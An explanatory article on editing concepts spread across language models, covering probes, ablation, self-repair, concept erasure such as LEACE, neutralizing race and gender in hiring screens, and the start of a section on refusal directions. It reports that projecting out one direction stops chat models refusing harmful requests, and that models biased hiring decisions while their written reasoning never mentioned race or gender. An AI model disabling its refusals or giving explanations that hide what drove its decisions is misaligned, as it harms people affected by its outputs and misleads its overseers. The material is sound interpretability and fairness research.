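# Safety interventions on concepts that are spread across a language model

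## What it means for a concept to be spread through a model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers mostly try to make such a model behave safely by training it on examples of good conduct, testing it, and filtering its output. A smaller group of methods works directly on the numbers inside the network. The developer chooses a concept in advance, such as a job applicant's race, deception, or knowledge of pathogens, and looks for the numbers that correspond to it. The developer can then delete those numbers, shift them, or monitor them while the model runs. These methods are attractive because, if a concept sat in one identifiable part of the network, a developer could remove that part and leave everything else alone.

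A concept need not sit in one part, however. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, trace the point back to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986 on concepts that a network represents across several units at once. The word "distributed" now covers at least four arrangements, and they differ in what it takes to get rid of the concept:

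- A concept may span many neurons that together form a single direction of activity.
- It may occupy several directions, which can make up a subspace, a cone or a curved surface.
- Several layers or components may hold it, each able to replace another.
- It may lie in the weights, the trained numbers that stay fixed while the model runs, and appear in the model's activity only when a prompt calls it up.

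### Activations, layers and probes

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer. An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, where d is often in the thousands.

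Almost all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer a layer adds to the activation it receives instead of replacing it. Writing h_ℓ for the activation after layer ℓ,

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

Here a_ℓ is the output of the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and m_ℓ is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's activation separately. The activation after the last layer is therefore the initial list plus everything the layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Anything layer 5 adds is still present at layer 30 unless a layer in between adds its opposite.

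In the strict sense, a neuron is part of the MLP. It takes a weighted sum of the incoming activation, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to the result. Many authors also use the word loosely for any single coordinate of an activation. A component is any part that a researcher can switch off separately, such as a neuron, an attention head, or a whole layer.

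Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that stays the same across contexts. To test whether activations carry a concept, a researcher collects activations from texts with and without it, then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. A linear probe computes w·x + b, a weighted sum of the activation x plus a constant, and compares the result with a threshold. Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.0.

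A high probe score shows that the concept can be read from the activations, but the model may not rely on it, since later layers may not use information from earlier ones. A flexible enough probe can also score well by fitting noise. The usual precaution, which Barez and colleagues credit to Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and count only how far the original probe's score exceeds that baseline.

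### Removing, steering and replacing

Most interventions start from a concept direction. The simplest recipe takes the average activation μ₁ over texts with the concept and the average μ₀ over texts without it, and subtracts:

r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

The division gives r a length of one, so that the product x·r measures how far an activation x lies along the concept direction. To remove the concept one subtracts exactly that much:

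x′ = x − (x·r)r

Every activation then has a value of zero along r. For example, if x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The part of x at right angles to r does not change.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction instead:

x′ = x + αr

Steering strengthens a concept when α is positive and weakens it when α is negative. People often call the weakening "suppressing" the concept, but steering moves all activations by the same amount, so the gap between an activation with the concept and one without it doesn't change. A probe trained at that layer after the shift would detect the concept as well as one trained before, even though the model may have stopped acting on it.

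According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), if one direction controls a behaviour, adding that direction should bring the behaviour about, and projecting it out should suppress it.

Researchers can also intervene on single neurons, by fixing neuron i at its average value mᵢ over some reference set of texts:

x′ᵢ = mᵢ

The average is a better replacement than zero because zero can be an extreme value for a neuron. If a neuron's value is normally around 5, setting it to zero gives later layers an input unlike anything in training. Another variant, resample ablation, copies in the neuron's value from an unrelated text. Ablation is the name for all these ways of cancelling what a component or direction contributes.

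### Leakage and damage

Residual leakage is whatever part of the targeted concept someone can still read, use or restore after an intervention. To check whether the concept can still be read, researchers need to train a new probe on the altered activations. The probe that supplied the direction for the intervention will fail by construction, so its failure doesn't show that the concept is gone. Careful researchers also try nonlinear probes and check later layers and other token positions.

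To test whether the model can still use the concept, researchers check its behaviour for the concept's effects in contexts that were not used to design the intervention, such as another language or a differently worded request. To test whether someone can restore the concept, they train the model further on a small amount of relevant text. If the ability returns much faster than a model without the ability would learn it, the intervention hid it without removing it.

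These tests can give conflicting results. A probe may recover a concept that no longer influences any output. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may have been using a piece of information even if its behaviour stays the same after that information is removed, because a redundant copy or another pathway may have preserved the behaviour.

Collateral damage is any loss or change in abilities and behaviours that the intervention was not meant to affect. General benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning detect severe damage, but a small loss in closely related knowledge would be hidden in a broad average. A developer who removes knowledge of how to culture dangerous pathogens should therefore test ordinary microbiology separately. Other safety behaviours also need testing, because the intervention can unexpectedly change ones that seem unrelated to its target.

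For example, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines whether a model can report that someone has injected a steering vector into its activations. In Google's Gemma3-27B, removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised the share of injections that the model reported from 10.8% to 63.8%. False reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. Whether or not this is harmful, it is a large change in a behaviour that few people would think to test after editing refusal.

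### Many neurons, one direction

Suppose that ten neurons each respond weakly to some concept. Each neuron's average value is 0.8 higher in texts with the concept than in texts without it. In both kinds of text, each neuron's values follow a bell curve around their average, with a standard deviation of 1, and vary independently of the other nine neurons.

The best linear probe adds the ten values. The sum's average differs by 8 between the classes and its standard deviation is √10, or about 3.16, so the classes are 2.53 standard deviations apart. With k neurons the separation is 0.8√k, and the AUROC is Φ(0.8√k/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Replacing neurons with their means, one after another, gives these results:

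| What remains | Separation in standard deviations | AUROC of the best linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| All ten neurons | 2.53 | 0.963 |
| Nine neurons | 2.40 | 0.955 |
| Five neurons | 1.79 | 0.897 |
| One neuron | 0.80 | 0.714 |
| Ten neurons, mean-difference direction removed | 0 | 0.500 |

A researcher who ablated each neuron on its own would see the score fall from 0.963 to 0.955 every time, and might conclude that none of them mattered. Much of the concept remains even after nine neurons are ablated. The single operation in the last row removes all of it. The difference between the class averages is the vector (0.8, 0.8, …, 0.8), so r = (1, 1, …, 1)/√10, and subtracting (x·r)r from every activation makes the two averages equal. Since the noise was already the same in both classes, nothing distinguishes them any more. The operation leaves the other nine dimensions of activity unchanged.

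Removing a direction can therefore work even when the concept is spread over many neurons. This holds well beyond this example, because no linear probe can provably beat a constant guess once the class averages are equal. If a concept still leaks after such a removal, the cause must lie in further directions, other layers or components, the weights, or a nonlinear code.

The direction removed has to be the difference of means. Researchers sometimes remove the weight vector of a trained probe instead, and the two coincide only in special cases like the one above. For example, two neurons might have unit noise with a correlation of 0.6, and the concept might raise only the first neuron, by 1. The best probe reaches an AUROC of 0.81 and gives the second neuron a negative weight, because subtracting it cancels some of the shared noise. Projecting out the difference of means lowers the AUROC of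 a newly trained probe to 0.5, whereas projecting out the first probe's direction lowers it only to 0.62. This leakage is an artefact of the method, and it helps to explain why an older technique, iterative nullspace projection, fits a probe, removes its direction, and then repeats the procedure with a new probe.

The most influential explanation for why a network would spread a concept over neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions that are exactly at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting interference, in which a reading along one feature's direction also picks up any active feature that overlaps with it. There is little interference if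 most features are inactive most of the time.

Overlap is also a simple geometric source of collateral damage. If two concepts have unit directions r and s with a cosine of 0.2 between them, steering by 10r moves the reading along s by 2, even if the developer meant to change only the first concept.

Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. Its best-known evidence is the polysemantic neuron, which responds to several apparently unrelated concepts. Shi and colleagues note that such neurons also arise when directions are perpendicular but don't line up with the neuron axes. Not every concept is spread thinly, either. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied how four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge a statement true or false. One or two neurons accounted for 52.7% to 56.6% of the total effect on the verdict.

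### Several directions, and codes that are not linear

The difference of means yields one direction, even when the concept has more. If a concept has several perpendicular directions r₁, …, r_k, they span a subspace, and removing the concept requires subtracting the component along each of them: x′ = x − Σ(x·rᵢ)rᵢ. A concept can also occupy a cone, in which any positively weighted mixture of certain directions expresses it. Or it may lie on a curved surface; a concept with a cyclic order, like the days of the week, could form a ring. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers a behaviour may be only one of its representations. Their example is refusal, for which later work has found several directions.

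*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* directly tested whether the ability to notice an injected vector depends on a single direction, and found evidence that it depends on more than one. The researchers split steering vectors for 500 concepts into 242 that Gemma3-27B detected fairly often and 258 that it mostly missed. They then divided each vector into its part along the mean-difference direction between the two groups and the remainder at right angles to it. Swapping the first part between the groups lowered the detection rate of the often-detected group from 66.1% to 39.0%, still far above the other group's 8.8%. Swapping the remainder instead lowered it almost as much, to 44.4%.

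The same work found a sign of nonlinearity. The researchers took pairs of well-detected concepts A and B and injected A − B, then its exact opposite, B − A. In 23.3% of pairs, the model reported both injections. A detector that only measures position along a line cannot do this, because if one vector raises its reading, the opposite vector lowers it. The logic of the test applies to concepts such as deception, but the percentages will not carry over, because noticing an injected vector is an unusual ability and this evidence comes mainly from one model.

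Standard linear tools can miss a concept that is encoded nonlinearly. Suppose one number in the activation is +2 or −2, equally often, when a concept is present, and 0 when it is absent. The difference of means is zero, so it gives no direction to remove, and a linear probe scores 0.5. Squaring the number separates the classes perfectly. Shi and colleagues give a related result for superposition. When two sparse features are stored in one dimension, a decoder that sets negative values to zero can recover both almost completely, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A linear probe at chance therefore rules out only a linear reading of the concept.

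### Components that replace one another

A concept can also recur across a network's layers. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, mapped this in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They linked two features in adjacent layers if their activations had a correlation above 0.9 over the tokens of a prompt. After discarding features that respond to almost anything, they found connected groups of features running through the layers, including one for China and one for Nigeria.

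Setting the China group to zero and amplifying the Nigeria group changed the model's answer about the capital of China from Beijing to Abuja. Such swaps succeeded in 96% of cases for facts about countries, 75% for translated words and 48% for transformations of verbs. Whole groups captured the concepts more fully than single features did, and ablating a group often left other tasks unaffected. The lower success rate for verbs suggests that finding such distinct groups depends partly on choosing well-defined concepts.

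A concept can be present in twenty layers without having twenty independent copies. The residual stream carries what an early layer adds forward to later layers, so much of what a probe finds at layer 20 may be the same signal it found at layer 3, and removing it once could be enough. Removal is harder when a later component can supply the concept again, for instance by fetching it from another token. Researchers encountered this problem while trying to measure how much each component matters.

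In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token. The total effect is how much ablating the layer changes that score, including through its effects on later layers. Over 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, ablating a layer commonly lowered the score by less than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers.

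Later layers made up the difference in two ways. A later attention layer contributed more, as layer 20 did in one example after layer 18 was ablated. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. The effect was strongest at the middle layers, where the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues called the attention layers' behaviour the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads, and the general phenomenon is called self-repair. It occurred in this model even though the model was trained without dropout, the practice of switching off random units during training, which an earlier guess had given as the cause. It is still unclear why a network would learn to compensate for ablations that never happen in normal use.

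Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single attention heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary training text. They defined the quantity as

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. The repair was partial on average and varied erratically from token to token, and sometimes the ablated model did better than the intact one.

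Perhaps 30% of the compensation for an ablated head came from normalization rather than from any active component. Before the final prediction, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ablating a head tends to shrink the stream, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Some of the rest came from small sets of neurons that normally erase what the head has added and have less to erase once the head is gone. Rushing and Nanda thought it unlikely that a single mechanism would explain all of the compensation.

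Two follow-ups from 2026 reach different conclusions. Gong, Lu and colleagues, in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, treat the replacements as dormant backups. Their main case is GPT-2 small completing a sentence in which John gives a drink to someone who must be Mary. Three attention heads are responsible for much of the model's ability to supply the name. Ablating them changes the model's margin for "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating both sets together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate ablations. Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from a component that does nothing. They therefore measure each candidate's importance before and after removing the main heads, and look for an increase. This method identified the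 known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model.

Ahmad and colleagues deny that anything wakes up. On their account a compensating neuron is a counterweight that opposes the main signal all the time, and ablation merely takes away what it was opposing. Deleting a component cannot decide the matter, because it tests only one point. So they varied the main neurons' signal by degrees, on a scale λ that runs from 1 (intact) through 0 (no information about true or false) to −1 (fully reversed), and measured the contribution E of each downstream unit. A backup that switches on should stay flat and then rise past some threshold. They found straight lines instead:

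E = own + γλ

where "own" is the unit's contribution apart from the main signal and γ is a fixed slope. Of 81 downstream units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, which is the mark of a counterweight. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the values in between fairly well.

The account covers one task, measured at one token, so it is too early to say that it rules out dormant backups in general. It has some independent support. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Patrawala and colleagues that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's additions in five of seven model families. This cancellation is absent before training and grows during it.

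The dispute affects how a developer would look for these components. The strength of a counterweight correlates with how closely its input weights align with the main neuron's output, so a developer could list likely counterweights before removing anything. Dormant backups can be detected only after a removal, so the developer would have to test again each time. On either account, a small effect from ablating a component is poor evidence that the component was unimportant, and a behaviour may survive the loss of the part that normally produces it.

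A looser kind of recovery can happen over the course of an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off the topic of a question. The models sometimes broke off, wrote that the answer was wrong and returned to the topic while the steering was still running. Llama-3.3-70B did this in 3.8% of cases, and smaller models did it less often. Zeroing 26 features associated with the recovery cut the rate of repeated attempts by 25%. The rate of recovery is low, but this resistance can counteract a developer's steering as well as an attacker's.

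### Knowledge in the weights

Everything so far concerns the model's activity while it processes a text. But knowledge of chemistry is stored in the weights even while the model is translating a poem, and activations carry some of that knowledge only when a prompt makes it relevant. A probe run on ordinary conversation may therefore find no trace of knowledge that the right question would bring out in full.

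Barez and colleagues review evidence that much factual knowledge lies in the MLP layers, which can act as a memory, with one weight matrix matching patterns in the incoming activation and a second adding the associated information to the residual stream. Researchers can locate a stored fact by corrupting activations and seeing which ones, when restored, recover it. But a component with a strong effect may hold only a small part of the mechanism, since transformers usually have spare capacity and can store and process the same information in several places. Editing the component with the largest effect therefore may not remove the fact.

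Interventions on activations leave the knowledge stored in the weights unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the weights can recover it by running the model without the projection or steering vector. Unlearning changes the weights so that the model stops showing the knowledge, but Barez and colleagues caution that it may suppress the behaviour without removing the underlying knowledge. The knowledge may remain even if the model fails to answer test questions and a probe performs at chance on the test prompts. Further training gives better evidence, provided that a model that never had the knowledge receives the same training for comparison. If the treated model recovers in a few hundred steps what the comparison model needs many thousands to learn, a good part of the knowledge was still in the treated model's weights.

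## Race and gender in hiring decisions

Two applicants with identical résumés should get the same answer from a screening model, whatever their race or gender. Race and gender were among the first concepts that researchers tried to remove from the internal representations of language software, and hiring is now one of the clearest cases where an internal edit changed behaviour as intended. The edit developed from a line of work called concept erasure, which had the stricter aim of making a concept impossible to recover from those representations.

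### From word vectors to LEACE

Early interventions targeted word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers so that words with similar uses lie close together. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction in these embeddings and subtracted it from words that should be neutral, such as the names of occupations. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two debiasing methods and concluded that they mostly hid gender rather than removing it, because it could still be recovered from the distances between the neutralized words. For example, "nurse" can have a value of zero along the gender direction and still lie close to other words that people associate with women.

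In 2020 Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly probes for a concept and projects it out. Repeating these steps removes more of the concept but also much other information. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) used the method to remove part of speech from BERT, an older Google model with 768-dimensional activations. Twenty rounds removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common class. The paper's own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removed 17.

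LEACE rests on a theorem. Let X be an activation and Z a label such as gender. The following conditions are equivalent:

- The covariance between X and Z is zero in every coordinate.
- The average of X is the same for every value of Z.
- No linear classifier predicts Z from X with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss function. (Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is convex.)

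If every class has the same average, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, provided the loss is convex. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every example with its class average cannot raise the classifier's expected loss. Because the averages are equal, the classifier then receives the same vector every time and can only make a constant guess.

Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE is the affine one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance:

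r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. The matrix W rescales activations so that they vary equally in all directions and without correlations, P projects onto whatever then correlates with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a label with two values the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · [w·(x − μ)] / (w·δ), with δ = μ₁ − μ₀ and w = Σ⁻¹δ

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. So LEACE measures the concept with the best least-squares probe, w, and subtracts it along the difference of means, δ. Take the earlier example of two neurons whose noise has a correlation of 0.6, where the concept raises only the first. Plain projection fixes the first neuron at a constant. LEACE sets it to the value that the second neuron predicts, which preserves the noise they share. If both classes are equally common, the mean squared change is 0.89, compared with 1.25 for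 fixing the neuron at its average.

Belrose and colleagues then erased gender from BERT's summary vectors for short biographies and tested a linear classifier that predicts each person's profession from these vectors. Its accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. To measure bias, they calculated the gap between how often the classifier correctly identified women and men in each profession, and combined the gaps over all professions. The combined gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose again to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier to the erased vectors.

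### What the theorem leaves open

The rebound is consistent with the theorem, even though the refitted classifier was also linear, because the theorem concerns women and men in the data as a whole, while the bias measure compares them within a profession. Suppose 80% of the women and 20% of the men in a dataset are nurses, and some score averages 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else. Women then average 0.8 and men 0.2. To equalize those averages while keeping nurses 1 point above others of the same gender, an eraser has to lower each woman's score by 0.6 relative to a man in the same job, which creates a gender gap among nurses that wasn't there before.

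*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) proves that this conflict always arises when the task and the attribute each have two values and are associated. Equalizing the overall averages then either destroys the linear signal for the task or leaves the attribute linearly readable within at least one task group. The proof does not directly apply to the biographies, which cover 28 professions, but the same mechanism probably explains part of the rebound.

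He and colleagues applied LEACE to embeddings of face photographs from four vision models, for 85 pairs of attributes. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear probe scored an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as LEACE guarantees. On new faces, linear probes scored 0.538 to 0.554, because averages estimated from one sample don't quite match those of another. Small neural networks scored 0.863 to 0.903. Equal averages don't limit what a nonlinear model can recover from embeddings, whether of faces or résumés.

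The guarantee also applies only at the layer where the eraser acts, since later layers can bring the concept back from other tokens. Belrose and colleagues therefore proposed concept scrubbing, which fits LEACE at every layer in turn, using activations already edited at earlier layers, because each edit changes what later layers receive. Scrubbing part of speech from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An older linear eraser, which ignores correlations between coordinates, raised the error to 3.24. Much of the damage from that eraser therefore came from unnecessary changes to the activations rather than from the loss of the concept.

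### Why anti-bias instructions failed

LEACE needs labelled examples, which for a modern model means deciding which tokens of a text carry a concept. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used a looser approach and judged it by the model's decisions. They asked models to screen candidates for an information technology job and decide whether to interview each one. They used 111 real résumés, each in versions that differed only in a name and pronouns suggesting a Black or White, male or female applicant. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between versions. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fair hiring, and the main results average over the four.

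The instructions worked in the simple setting that earlier studies had used, where racial gaps in the open models were at most about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, job locations, and a description of its culture from the careers page of Meta or General Motors, as a real employer might. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these changes, gaps reached as much as 12 points. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points with Meta's description. Wherever bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

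The language about diversity on Meta's page seemed a likely cause, but deleting it left gaps of similar size. Asking commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but adding the instruction to be selective brought it back. The written reasoning did not help reveal the problem either. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

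Part of the explanation may be that the bare setting left little room for bias to show, since the open models recommended 86% to 95% of candidates for interview. In the realistic setting, Mistral recommended 40% and Gemma-3 12B 54%, so many more candidates were near the borderline, where even a small effect from a name can change the recommendation. A near-zero gap when models recommend most candidates is therefore weak evidence that an instruction has worked.

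### Setting race to a neutral value

Karvonen and Marks next edited the activations of four open models: Mistral Small 24B and three of Google's Gemma models. They did not take the race and gender directions from résumés. They used a synthetic dataset by Tamkin and colleagues, in which a language model had written short decision scenarios about people of different demographics. At each layer, and for race and gender separately, the procedure was:

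1. Average the activations over all tokens for each of the two groups, giving μ₊ and μ₋.
2. Divide the difference μ₊ − μ₋, coordinate by coordinate, by the standard deviation of the activations, and scale the result to length one. This is the direction u.
3. Compute the midpoint between the groups, b = ½(μ₊·u + μ₋·u).
4. Whenever the model runs, replace each activation v with v′ = v − Σ(v·u − b)u, where the sum covers the race and gender directions.

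The last step is affine concept editing, a technique that Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose developed in work on refusal. If White applicants average 12 along the race direction and Black applicants average 10, the edit sets every activation's value along that direction to 11, the midpoint. Editing two directions at once gives exactly the intended values only if the directions are at right angles. Ordinary ablation would set the value to 0, which can be as extreme here as it is for a single neuron. Both edits make the value constant, so they remove the same information and differ only in how much they disturb the model. In early trials, zeroing the directions worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suspect that the Gemma-3 models' unusually large activations caused this.

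With the neutral value, bias in the realistic settings fell below 2.5 percentage points in every case, and usually below 1. The edit also worked on résumés that were anonymous except for membership of an alumni network, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. The models favoured the Howard and Morehouse graduates, and directions from an unrelated synthetic dataset removed most of that preference. A college can suggest prestige or region as well as race, but removing most of the preference with a race direction is good evidence that race caused much of it.

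The costs differed by model. MMLU, in the table below, is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | MMLU before and after | Interview rate, bare setting | Interview rate, realistic setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% → 79.82% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% → 75.19% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% → 76.18% | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
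| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% → 69.48% | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

The edited Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points on questions unrelated to job applicants, and its interview rate in the realistic setting rose by 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain the whole increase here. Closing a 12-point gap raises the average by 6 points if everyone ends up at the favoured group's rate. Even if race and gender gaps of that size both closed in this way, the average would rise by only 12 points. The edited model must therefore also have become more lenient towards everybody, a change that an employer would notice but that can't be detected by measuring bias alone.

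### Why a simple edit was enough

Concepts spread over several directions and layers should be hard to neutralize with one vector per layer. Several features of the hiring task probably made this easier, although no experiment has separated their effects.

The model answers yes or no, so the edit only has to keep race and gender from affecting that answer, not everything else the model could do with the same information. The effect of race and gender was also modest before the edit, since most candidates got the same decision under either name.

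The signal may also have had few sources. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format from 1 to 10, under twelve pairs of male and female names. Résumés with female names scored about 0.16 points higher. Telling the models to disregard name and gender did not change this advantage by a statistically significant amount. Blanking out the names reduced it by 0.135 points from a baseline of 0.139. That analysis excluded GPT-4o because it refused 42% of the requests with blanked names.

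That result is less informative than it seems, because the two versions differed only in the name. Blanking it made them identical, so any remaining difference was noise. Real applications contain other signals. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues in which hobbies and mentions of languages introduced bias into anonymized résumés. The college test is more informative because a name filter would not have removed "Morehouse", while the edit to the activations did not depend on which words conveyed race.

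The breadth of the edit probably mattered too. Karvonen and Marks edited every token at every layer, which left few places from which later components could restore the information. A narrower edit by Nguyen and Tan (2025), which erased a race subspace from two smaller models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, reportedly removed only about half of the bias and worked poorly on prompts in a different format. The two studies also used different models and methods, so this is only weak evidence that breadth made the difference.

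### Stopping use without erasing information

A model whose decisions no longer depend on race may still encode race in its activations, because later layers may not use that information. Erasing information means that no method can recover it from the activations, whereas stopping its use means only that the rest of the network, with its present weights, gives the same output whatever the information is. If every activation that leads to an answer is statistically independent of race, the answer must be independent of race too.

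Karvonen and Marks claim only to neutralize the influence of race and gender on the model's decisions. They note that the model may still understand, for example, the stereotypical association between nurses and caregiving.

The edit is also likely to leave some demographic information behind. Dividing by the standard deviations in step 2 turns u away from the difference of means, so the LEACE theorem no longer applies. Suppose race shifts two coordinates by 1 each, and their noise is independent with standard deviations of 1 and 4. The resulting direction lies mostly along the less noisy coordinate. After the edit, the group averages still differ, mostly in the noisier coordinate, and a new linear probe reaches an AUROC of 0.55, down from 0.77. Projecting out the difference of means would have reduced it to 0.5. The remaining signal is weak in this example, but it can add up across the thousands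 of coordinates in a real model.

Information left in the activations after erasure matters more if the classifier or layers that use them are trained again. In the biography experiment, the original classifier made little use of the remaining gender information, but the refitted one picked up more of it. Similarly, if a developer trained a hiring model further with the edit in place, its later layers might learn to use whatever race information was left.

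Asking the same model a different question can also make the concept affect its answers again. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave older models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, identical résumés under different names or pronouns. Across all models, women were 14.46% more likely than men to be hired. Yet most of the models, though not GPT-4 or Gemini, recommended lower pay for women. The pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar overall and 11 cents in the worst case. Gender can favour women in one decision and men in another, which is a good reason to test pay separately even after an edit has equalized interview rates.

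The developer of a hiring tool may only need to stop the model from using race. Fully erasing information about race and gender would be a drawback in a general assistant, which has to understand pronouns and discrimination law. Full erasure matters when other people will train their own classifiers on the activations, as happens when an organization shares embeddings instead of raw documents.

### Erasure against nonlinear readers

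Meeting that standard requires preventing nonlinear classifiers from detecting the concept, and Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no tractable method could do this in general without destroying other information. In the worst case, the concept could be encrypted, and an erasure method would have to break the encryption to find it. Recent methods try to stop only the classifiers that people actually train.

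*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) learns a projection that makes the whole distribution of activations match between groups, not only the average. It measures the mismatch with a kernel distance that is zero only when two distributions are identical. The number of dimensions the projection keeps is adjustable, and keeping fewer removes more of the concept but also more of the other information in the activations.

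*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tests earlier erasure methods on biographies and tweets. In the two main comparisons, the best of those methods still let a nonlinear classifier predict gender or race 8 to 14 percentage points better than chance. The paper's own method, Obliviator, reduced the classifier to chance by training a series of small networks, each of which further weakens the statistical dependence between the model's vectors and the erased attribute. On the biographies, this made predictions of profession less accurate. The loss was smaller for vectors from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model than for BERT's, which suggests that it depends partly on how a given model mixes gender with profession, and not only on how the two are correlated in the world.

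*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) further reduces the loss of other information when gender is erased. One network compresses each vector into a code, and a second rebuilds the vector from the code and the person's gender. The code therefore doesn't need to contain gender, and a penalty during training discourages any dependence between the code and gender. On BERT's vectors for the biographies, classifiers guessed gender from the code with about 56% accuracy, roughly chance, and profession with about 74%. With Obliviator, profession accuracy was 56% to 61% at the same level of erasure. With vectors from a small Llama model, profession accuracy was about 81%, but classifiers still guessed gender correctly 63% of the time.

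Simai and colleagues also prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the independence is exact, the code contains nothing about gender and everything else about the text. Training only approximates both conditions. The proof also assumes that everything else about a text is independent of gender, which is untrue of professions in biographies. They warn against treating erasure as a guarantee of fairness.

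The erasure tests in all three studies use one fixed vector per word or text. The hiring edit had to change every token's activations at every layer of a running model and leave them usable by the next layer. Nonlinear erasure has not yet been shown to work under those conditions.

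## Refusal and its several directions

Developers want to keep refusal in a model, unlike race, which the developer of a hiring tool wants to neutralize. Safety training teaches a chat model to decline some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Researchers have used refusal more than any other behaviour to test whether a single direction can carry something that matters for safety, because nearly every chat model refuses some requests, lists of harmful and harmless requests are easy to assemble, and the outcome is close to a yes or no. The answer also matters in practice because a safeguard that depends on one direction has a single point of failure.

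### The single-direction claim

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction that controlled refusal by the usual two-part test. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Other abilities changed little, and the researchers took the result as a sign that safety training was brittle.

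This was good evidence that one direction was enough to control refusal in these models, but it could not show that only one such direction existed, because the researchers used a difference of means, which always yields a single direction.

### Cones and independence

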